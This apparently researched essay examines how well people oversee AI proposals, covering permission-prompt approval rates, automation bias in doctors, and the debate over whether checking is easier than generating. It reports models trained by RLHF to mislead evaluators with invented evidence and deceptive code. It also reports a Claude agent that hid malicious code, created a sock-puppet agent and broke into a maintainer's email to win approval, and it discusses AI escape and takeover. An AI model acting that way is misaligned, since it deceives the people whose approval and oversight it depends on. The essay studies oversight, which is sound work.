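Their model assumes that the proposer knows exactly what the chooser will accept. Suppose instead that the manager's ideal is equally likely to be 3 or 5, and the vendor's system can't tell which. The manager would accept an offer of 6 in either case, but would accept 10 only if the ideal is 5. A rejected offer leaves spending at zero. If the system's loss equals the distance between spending and 10, offering 6 gives a loss of 4 and offering 10 gives an average loss of 5, so the system offers 6. A manager whose ideal is 5 then gets 6 instead of the 10 the system would have offered if it had known.

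Telling the AI more about what you want can leave you worse off if it doesn't share your goals. In the model of Dong and colleagues, the assistant shares the shopper's goals, so a more precise message leads to better products. A proposer with other goals can use the same message to work out the worst offer the shopper would still accept.

Groups can be influenced this way too. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), which grew out of a real committee's decision, reports that within some range of circumstances, a person can apparently control a group's decision by controlling only its agenda. The paper could not yet define the limits of that range.

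### Lists built to contain the right answer

Some designers build lists with a known chance of including the right answer. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a system that makes people choose from a short list of possible answers, called a prediction set. For a program that recognizes objects in photographs, the list would contain possible names for the object.

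1. Run the program on a sample of photographs whose correct labels are known, and record the probability that it gives to each correct label.
2. Decide how often the list should contain the right label, say 90% of the time. Find the cutoff that about 90% of the recorded probabilities reach.
3. For each new photograph, list every label whose probability reaches the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 5%, a clear photograph of a dog might produce a list containing only "dog," and a blurred one "dog, cat, bear." Designers can raise the chance that the list includes the right answer, but this makes the lists longer and the choice harder. The guarantee holds only on average over many photographs, and only if the new ones resemble the sample.

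In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested the idea on 2,751 people, who labeled 1,200 distorted photographs using 16 possible labels. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the program was right 84.8%. Some participants had to choose from the list, while others could also pick "Other" and give a different label.

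People who had to choose from the list did better than those who could also answer "Other" at every competitive setting of the cutoff. "Other" helps when the list lacks the right label and the person knows it, and it hurts when the person rejects a list that contains the right label. People with that option gave a wrong answer when the list contained the right label more often than they gave the right answer when the list lacked it. Participants were also more accurate with shorter lists, as long as the list contained the right label and the photograph wasn't too easy.

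This seems to contradict the agenda-setter model, in which the right to refuse is the manager's main protection. But the program in the experiment did not benefit from people choosing one label over another, its lists had a measured error rate, and it was more accurate than the people using it. Under those conditions, an exit mostly lets people make mistakes. A vendor's system that profits from the choice is not guaranteed to meet any of these conditions, and for a new factory plan there is no sample of correct answers to calibrate the list against. An exit reduces accuracy somewhat when the list is good, and it matters most when nobody has measured the list's quality.

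*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from labels to actions. In the study, 1,600 people played a game in which a wildfire spreads across a 10-by-10 map and the player puts out one burning tile per turn. An AI agent scored every burning tile, and players could choose only among tiles that scored close enough to the best one. The researchers varied the cutoff, from allowing only the top-scoring tile to allowing every burning tile.

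Players did best when they chose only among tiles that scored within roughly 0.1 of the top tile, on a scale from 0 to 1. They did about 30% better than people playing without help, and 2.3% better than the agent playing alone. Most of the improvement over unaided play therefore came from the agent narrowing the options, and the players' picks added a little. The game was a toy one with a single clear goal, and the agent had no reason to leave good tiles out.

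### Length, order and defaults

A longer list can lead to a worse result, though it wouldn't if people could evaluate options without effort. *Candidate Set Size and Voting Behavior* (2026) reviews why this happens: people often consider only part of a long list, and they may give up without choosing. In the best-known experiment, shoppers offered 24 kinds of jam were less likely to buy any than shoppers offered 6.

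The evidence from AI-generated options is weaker. In the drone study, people found the best design less often among 8 or 16 options than between 2. But random guessing would find it half the time with 2 designs and about 6% of the time with 16, so some drop was to be expected. The study also used different design problems for the three list lengths. And the third-best of 16 designs may well be better than the best of 2.

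The display format had a clearer effect. Participants chose most accurately when they saw only tables and charts of performance. In the problem with two designs, 55 of the 155 participants who had chosen the better but odd-looking drone switched to the conventional one when the researchers added pictures. Xu and colleagues measured quality with a flight simulator, so the pictures may have revealed practical problems that the simulator missed, such as difficult maintenance. If the pictures revealed no such problems, the extra information lowered r.

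Consulting several advisers can also serve as an alternative to a longer list. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from AI models that were each right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with a small panel than with a single adviser, but five advisers helped no more than three. If the advisers' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. Participants relied too much on the advice when the advisers all agreed. One dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

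The order of a list can also matter, at least when it reflects what other people chose. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs after seeing how often others had downloaded each one. When the songs appeared in random positions, a song's own appeal (its popularity among people who saw no download counts) predicted its later success better than the first 30 listeners' choices did. The reverse was true when the songs were listed in order of downloads, so chance early downloads could keep a song near the top.

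*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) found that list order didn't significantly change how unusual or varied people's choices of films, books or podcasts were when all 150 options were in view. A particular item might still have gained from being listed first.

Defaults, the options that take effect unless someone changes them, have a longer research record. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) revisits two well-known experiments in which people were more likely to be organ donors, or to buy green energy, when that was the default. Neither experiment involved AI advice, but guidance collected in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) tells designers to list the most likely option first and, where it makes sense, to preselect it so that people can finish without reading the rest.

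Preselecting the top-ranked option saves time when the ranking is good, but it also reduces how much information a choice conveys. If 90% of users accept the preselected option and the rest spread evenly over the other three, an average pick conveys about 0.6 bits, compared with 2 bits if users chose all four equally often. Whoever set the default then makes most of the decision, even though users still see four options.

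## How carefully do people review what an AI proposes?

Letting a person choose among an AI's proposals adds little safety if the person barely looks at them. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people notice an obviously bad proposal. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who worked with a coding agent in an environment set up for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the screen showed a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary permission request. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

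The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic gave the same commands to Claude Code's auto mode, whose reviewing model blocked 937 of them (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
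| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If testers and auto mode both had to approve every command, they would have stopped 943, only 6 more than auto mode did alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed, where their review could have made a difference.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although the testers who got through that many requests may have been quick to approve from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

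The testers had none of their own work to lose, and a developer who could damage their company's database might read more carefully. Someone paid to finish a coding task also has a reason to keep clicking. But the design should also have made the danger easier to catch, because people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and real mistakes are often less obvious than the planted command. The 13.6% figure doesn't measure how many harmless requests the testers refused. Anthropic published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison.

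Anthropic also examined real work sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

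People did better in an experiment where harmful requests were common. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them malicious. Those who saw an ordinary prompt stopped 45% of the malicious requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The two studies differ in many ways, but people are probably more likely to look for trouble when half the requests are harmful than when they have just approved 50 harmless commands and expect another.

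Some of the volunteers' mistakes came from what the prompt left out. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks routine, so the request seems fine to anyone who can't see how the agent made the file. When the screen also showed the user's instructions, the exact details of the action and a log of earlier steps, volunteers approved 32.5% of the malicious requests. The median decision took 39 seconds, compared with 16 for the ordinary prompt.

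### What a 97% approval rate shows

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's August figures. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the rate at 93%. The rise could mean that users are paying less attention or that better models propose fewer actions worth refusing.

An approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests the user should have refused. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user who refuses those 10, plus 20 harmless but unnecessary ones, approves 97%. A user who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but stops only 0.3 harmful requests on average. Planting a dangerous command, as Anthropic did, is one way to tell these users apart.

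Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they don't approve everything. But a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, because rejecting a plan is a natural way to ask for changes. A single command, by contrast, is usually a small step toward something the user has already requested.

Plans also give people more information to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval screens and finds that plans are among the most informative. When a command needs approval, most products show the raw command on a single line. Plans also tend to come at a natural pause, while permission requests repeatedly interrupt the work.

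The 39% figure doesn't show that people would catch a dangerous step in a plan. A developer might reject a plan for using the wrong software library and never notice the line that deletes a backup. To measure how often people catch dangerous steps, researchers would have to plant some in plans and count how many people object to them.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, suggests that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep working, and not necessarily because they trust it. When a user refuses an action, agents look for another way to reach the same goal. This is useful if the user objects only to that command, but a user who objects to its purpose may have to refuse several more.

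### Approving everything in advance

Many users avoid the requests by granting permission in advance. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed a whole programming language, such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, since a Python program can delete files or send data over the network. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

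A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users had at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In a study of 16 people, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully.

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data from earlier in 2026 showing that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of the agent's steps. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when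 something goes wrong.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had approved all actions in advance, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. The reports can't show how many of the 80 incidents users would have prevented by reading every prompt.

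### Reviewing finished code

People also miss problems when they have time to inspect the work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Before handing in the code, participants could read it, test it on their own examples and question the agent.

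Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they were wrong as when they were right, so asking them how sure they were would have caught few of the mistakes. The time they spent was a better indicator. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

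Programmers who were more skilled in Python fixed more of the defects. Beginners fixed about 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent's code had visibly failed in the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These groups are small. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

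### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation, and much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, where experimenters can plant errors in an AI's advice and see whether doctors correct them.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 study in which Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients. Four drafts contained serious errors. One described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and only five doctors flagged it. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four errors, although 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

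The doctors were working in a simulation, and some might have missed the child's symptoms even without an AI draft. Doctors may also ignore many drafts in ordinary practice. In a hospital trial by Garcia and colleagues, reported by Physician's Weekly, 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of the AI's drafts. But using few drafts doesn't protect patients if doctors review those few the way Biro and colleagues observed.

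Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's advice. One group's advice was sound, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three cases. Average scores were 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the errors, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The errors affected only half of the second group's cases, so the loss on those cases may have been nearer 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

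The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it can't show how the doctors would have done alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, dealt with this by running the AI even when doctors couldn't see it. Thirteen family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors' first diagnoses matched it 55.8% of the time if they had seen it and 38.8% of the time if they hadn't.

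Many of the doctors who agreed with the AI's mistake would therefore have made the same mistake alone. The remaining 17 points may be automation bias, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Overall, the assistant helped doctors, who included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. One of the study's three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

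Experience protects people only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggestions they were shown came from an AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

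| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Offering people several answers can make them less likely to think for themselves. In an experiment with 101 radiologists, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), some saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, some saw five in order of likelihood, and some saw one with step-by-step reasoning. When the AI's top answer was wrong, radiologists with the ranked list gave that answer in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for those with a single diagnosis and about 30% for those who saw the reasoning.

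Radiologists with the list did about as well overall as those without any AI, while those who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 points higher. But the AI made somewhat different mistakes in each format, which complicates the comparison. On cases where it was right in every format or wrong in every format, seeing the reasoning gave no significant advantage. Still, the experiment doesn't support the hope that a ranked list makes people compare the options.

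People differ in how readily they follow AI recommendations. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study in which participants, most of them nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted them less on average than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists mostly relied on their own judgment.

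People may not recognize bad advice even after seeing its results. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed physicians an AI that labeled fictitious patients as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment, although all the patients were equally sensitive. The physicians struggled to learn that the labels were wrong, even after treating a series of patients and seeing the results.

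### Refusing good advice

People also reject advice they should accept. In MUFASA, a European air traffic control project, researchers recorded how 16 controllers steered simulated aircraft away from collisions. They later showed the controllers the same traffic situations in disguise, with solutions presented as advice from a machine. Half of the solutions were the controller's own. According to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, the controllers rejected 61 of their own 256 solutions, or 23.8%.

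Distrust of machines is one possible explanation. Another is that controllers solve the same problem differently on different days, so a solution they chose one day may not appeal to them on another. The display might also have made it hard to see why a solution was good. Westin, Borst and Hilburn's *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* tested all three explanations with 14 controllers.

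The researchers had each controller solve the same conflict four times. Ten controllers were consistent every time by at least one measure, such as always turning an aircraft to the right, but only six always moved the same aircraft. Some rejections could therefore come from ordinary inconsistency. To test for distrust, the researchers told experienced controllers that some advice came from a human colleague and some from automation. The controllers said they preferred the human source, but only four or five took part, too few to settle how much distrust matters. The different displays had little effect in the simulations.

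Rejecting a good solution did little harm here because controllers could use another one that worked. In medicine, rejecting a correct answer can lead to a wrong diagnosis. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI's answer differed from theirs in 499 cases. They switched to its answer in 395 of these, and 95.9% of those final diagnoses were correct. They rejected its answer in the other 104, and only 31.7% of those final diagnoses were correct.

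Senior specialists rejected the AI's answer most often, in about a third of disagreements, and were right in 42.3% of those cases. Across all 1,300 assessments, the clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing the AI's answer and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. Making these clinicians more skeptical of the AI might have prevented some of the 46 errors, but it could also have prevented some of the 384 corrections.

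### When review makes the result worse

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Decision-making tasks tended to show losses, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

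For example, suppose a reviewer corrects 30% of an AI's wrong answers and replaces 5% of its right answers with wrong ones.

| AI's right answers out of 100 | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right answers after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 9 | 3.5 | 75.5 |
| 90 | 3 | 4.5 | 88.5 |
| 95 | 1.5 | 4.75 | 91.75 |

When the AI is wrong about one time in seven, the reviewer corrects as many answers as they spoil. With a more accurate AI, the same reviewer makes the results worse overall, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. To keep helping as the AI improves, the reviewer has to find a larger share of its errors or override it less often when it is right.

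The experiments in the meta-analysis predate most of today's language models, but a later trial fits the pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared 50 doctors with and without access to a language model. Their median scores were 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access (*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*), so the doctors who had access missed most of the possible improvement.

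More recent results are better. Cusacovich and colleagues and Spitzer and colleagues both found gains, but they compared doctors who had AI advice with doctors who had none. That comparison shows whether the advice helps doctors, while the value of the doctors' review depends on how the AI would have done alone.

Counting right answers also treats every mistake as equally serious, which makes sense for a set of test cases but not for a coding agent's commands. When a user refuses a harmless command, the agent can usually find another way and lose a minute or two, but approving a command that wipes a company's only copy of its customer records may cause a permanent loss. A reviewer who refuses dozens of harmless commands for every disaster prevented would score badly on accuracy but could still be worth having. The testers in Anthropic's experiment let 86% of the dangerous commands through,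 so they would prevent few of those disasters.

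## Can people judge proposals from a system that knows more than they do?

The testers in Anthropic's experiment could have recognized the dangerous command by reading it carefully. Careful reading helps less when a proposal depends on facts the reader doesn't know. A manager could study an AI's design for a chemical plant for a week and still not know whether a new catalyst will corrode the pipes.

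Many people who want humans to stay in charge of very capable AI rely on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing it. If they are right, people could choose well among proposals they could never have written.

### When is checking easy?

*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives an extreme example of work that is easier to check than to do. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku puzzles and websites as other examples. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but a user can quickly check whether it works.

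The user can't check everything that matters, though. Most proposals have some features that are easy to check and others that are hard. On a website, for example, the user can easily see whether photos load but may not notice that the site leaks passwords.

| Proposal | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Factors of a large number | Whether they multiply to the number | Nothing that matters |
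| Driving route | Whether it reaches the destination | Whether another route would be faster |
| Computer program | Whether it passes a given test | Whether it is free of security holes |
| Ten-year plan for a factory | Whether the budget adds up | How competitors and neighbors will react |

A single test can show that a route reaches its destination, but a reviewer has to rule out every possible attack to show that a program has no security holes. The factory plan is even harder to judge, because its results depend on facts nobody knows yet.

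### Christiano and Wentworth

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano argues that checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research and development. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gave a counterexample in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. It is easy to write a program that is certain to stop, such as one that prints a single word, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

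Christiano answered that people who delegate work can reject unclear cases. Someone who asks for a pile of sand over six inches tall can reject one that is too close to call and ask for a taller pile. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop.

Wentworth replied that this fails if the proposer is trying to fool the checker, because the program will then look as if it obviously stops. He added that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. A programmer can stick to familiar methods, while a reviewer has to be ready for anything another programmer might have done.

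Christiano agreed that verifying arbitrary software is hard, but he thought people could manage with an easier check. People can usually confirm a security hole once it has been pointed out, and AI systems could point them out. He had looked at results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could quickly recognize the tricks once someone had explained them. Another reader objected that confirming each reported flaw doesn't show that none remain.

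How much this matters depends on how many misses people can tolerate. Christiano argued that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud, not near certainty. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of harmful proposals, and a system makes ten of them. If the reviewers reject the ones they catch but keep using the system, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.9^10, if catches are independent). If they stop using the system after the first catch, the chance falls to 10%, because a harmful proposal gets through only if they miss the first one. But to stop then, they would have to recognize the proposal as sabotage or be willing to abandon a useful system over what may be only a mistake.

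In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth guessed that this disagreement explains most of his others with Christiano. He thinks most things in his house are worse than they need to be in ways he doesn't notice, so their makers have little reason to improve them. A buyer can tell immediately that a chair is comfortable, but may never connect it with a sore neck months later. Wentworth says he couldn't check a proof that a particular refrigerator was the best one for him, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly.

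Readers replied that people still live far better by buying refrigerators than by building them. That is a good answer if the hidden faults are minor, like the sore neck, but a poor one if a single fault could be a disaster or the seller is hiding it on purpose. Wentworth himself thinks there is a significant chance that people will successfully hand most alignment research to AI, though he doesn't expect it to work in the usual case.

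### Plans that nobody can check

Yudkowsky goes further than Wentworth. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that people could not check any AI output powerful enough to protect the world from dangerous AI.

1. A much more capable AI considers options that people would not think of.
2. Its proposals take effect in a world that people only partly understand, so they can't tell from a proposal whether the consequences will be good.
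3. A plan that achieves what people can't achieve themselves has to use knowledge they lack. If they could foresee everything the plan would do, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field.
4. An AI that understands its situation can choose its outputs to deceive people.

Yudkowsky compares people reading a plan from a system that knows more than they do to people in the thirteenth century looking at the design of an air conditioner. Even if the design were correct, they would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine uses laws of physics they don't know.

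One response is to use powerful AI only for actions that seem harmless. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that harmless-looking actions can still require dangerous abilities. Its main example is an AI that only talks, used to persuade politicians to ban dangerous AI. If ordinary arguments would persuade them, people can make those arguments without the AI. If not, the AI has to predict people's reactions in detail and steer them toward an unlikely result, and it could use the same abilities to escape its operators' control.

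The supplement raises a different problem for an AI that only outputs mathematical proofs. Software can check the proofs, but nobody has named a theorem whose proof would stop someone else from building a dangerous AI. Nor can the AI prove that it is safe to use, because that is not a mathematical statement. Limiting an AI to tasks whose results can be checked may therefore leave it unable to prevent the danger from other AIs.

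Christiano mainly replies that no single act has to save the world. Weaker AI systems could help by generating ideas, finding problems with them and suggesting changes, well before any system was catastrophically dangerous. He expects early projects of great importance to consist of many smaller tasks with shorter feedback loops. People could then check many results along the way, though they could still miss a problem that appears only when the parts are combined.

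The third premise also sets a higher standard than most choices need, since people rarely foresee everything a plan will do. The thirteenth-century villagers could run the air conditioner for a summer and see whether it cooled the room and whether anyone near it fell ill. A trial like this can work without any knowledge of physics, but it would miss slow or distant effects. Air conditioners and refrigerators used chlorofluorocarbons for decades before chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

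A trial is also less informative if the AI is trying to pass it. It could suggest a plan that causes harm only after people have adopted it everywhere. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore most convincing when the system may be deceptive and people can't try its plan on a small scale or reverse it. But people can try or reverse many useful proposals, such as a new schedule for a factory's deliveries.

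### How training can favor proposals that look good

Training can lead a system to produce misleading proposals even if the system has no plan of its own. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method developers use, people rate a model's answers and a second model learns to predict the ratings. Training then adjusts the first model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings.

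Raters can reward only what looks good to them. Suppose an answer's apparent quality is the sum of its real quality and its polish, and that the two vary independently and by the same amount. Then answers that look two points better than average are, on average, one point better in real quality and one point better in polish. If polish varies more than real quality, it makes up more than half of the apparent improvement. *AGI Ruin* adds that raters make predictable mistakes, so a model that learns exactly what they reward also learns to exploit those mistakes.

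In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in practice. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers compared how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs before and after the model's approval training.

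| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests standing in for a human check | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote tangled programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of but failed others. Evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' output as on the untrained models', so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

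*The Policy Cliff* (2025) cited these results as a real-world demonstration of its theory that a flawed reward can tip a model into a different and more harmful style of behavior. But the experiment had serious problems, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the model that assigned the rewards never saw the stories. The code also cut off the endings of about a third of the programming problems because they exceeded the length limit.

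Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for one of the two story settings and also switched to a newer model. Accuracy rose during training from 49%, roughly chance, to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

Wen and colleagues still showed that those particular models fooled people, but their numbers are poor evidence of how much ordinary approval training misleads anyone. Because of the flaw, a model that could not read the story was scored by another that could not check its answers, so sounding plausible was almost the only way to score well. Once both models had the story, right answers scored higher. People who choose among proposals they can't check are in much the same position as the scoring model without the story.

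Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. Christiano made the same general point at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his example, which came from a safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge, but it needed a human maintainer's approval. The agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as a user and supported the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. The AI tried to deceive the person whose approval it needed, though one case can't show how common such behavior is.

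Christiano is confident in checking, but according to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he considers an AI takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible.

Questioning a model about its proposal may not help much either. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models trained on human approval can treat a request to reconsider as a sign that their first answer was wrong. A manager who asks "Are you sure?" may then get a different answer even when the first was correct, so the change is little help in deciding which answer to trust.

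### How persuasive is AI?

A proposal usually comes with arguments in its favor, so a persuasive AI could win approval for a bad one. Language models have repeatedly changed people's opinions in experiments, sometimes more effectively than other people did.

An AI can also mislead people without stating anything false, for instance by leaving out facts that count against the design it recommends. Some of the models Wen and colleagues trained picked out passages of a story that seemed to support a wrong answer. Even evaluators who checked the passages against the story found this hard to catch.

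Persuasion matters less when the chooser can test a claim directly. An engineer can measure whether a pipe corrodes, however persuasive the AI's argument that it won't.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that a sufficiently persuasive AI could perhaps convince almost anyone of almost anything. But an AI doesn't need to be that persuasive to affect a choice. If two factory designs seem about equally good to the managers, a little persuasion is enough to decide which one they choose. One obvious defense is to ask for the case against each design as well as the case for it.

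### Critics and debates

An AI critic looks for flaws in a proposal and leaves the decision to a person. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a model that writes an entire code base. People would miss many of the subtle bugs, but if another model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily judge whether it is real. Using a critic this way puts Christiano's argument about security holes into practice.

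In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to critique code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so their contribution was mostly to discard false alarms.

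In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person decides who is right. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave the debaters a story that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. When the judges were weaker AI models, the figures were 76% and 48%.

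This result is encouraging because the judges knew less than the debaters, just as the choosers in this section know less than the system. But the debaters could quote the story, and the interface confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Two systems debating a ten-year factory plan would have no such text to quote, and much of their argument would be about the future. Debate also adds little if both sides share a false belief or cooperate against the judge.

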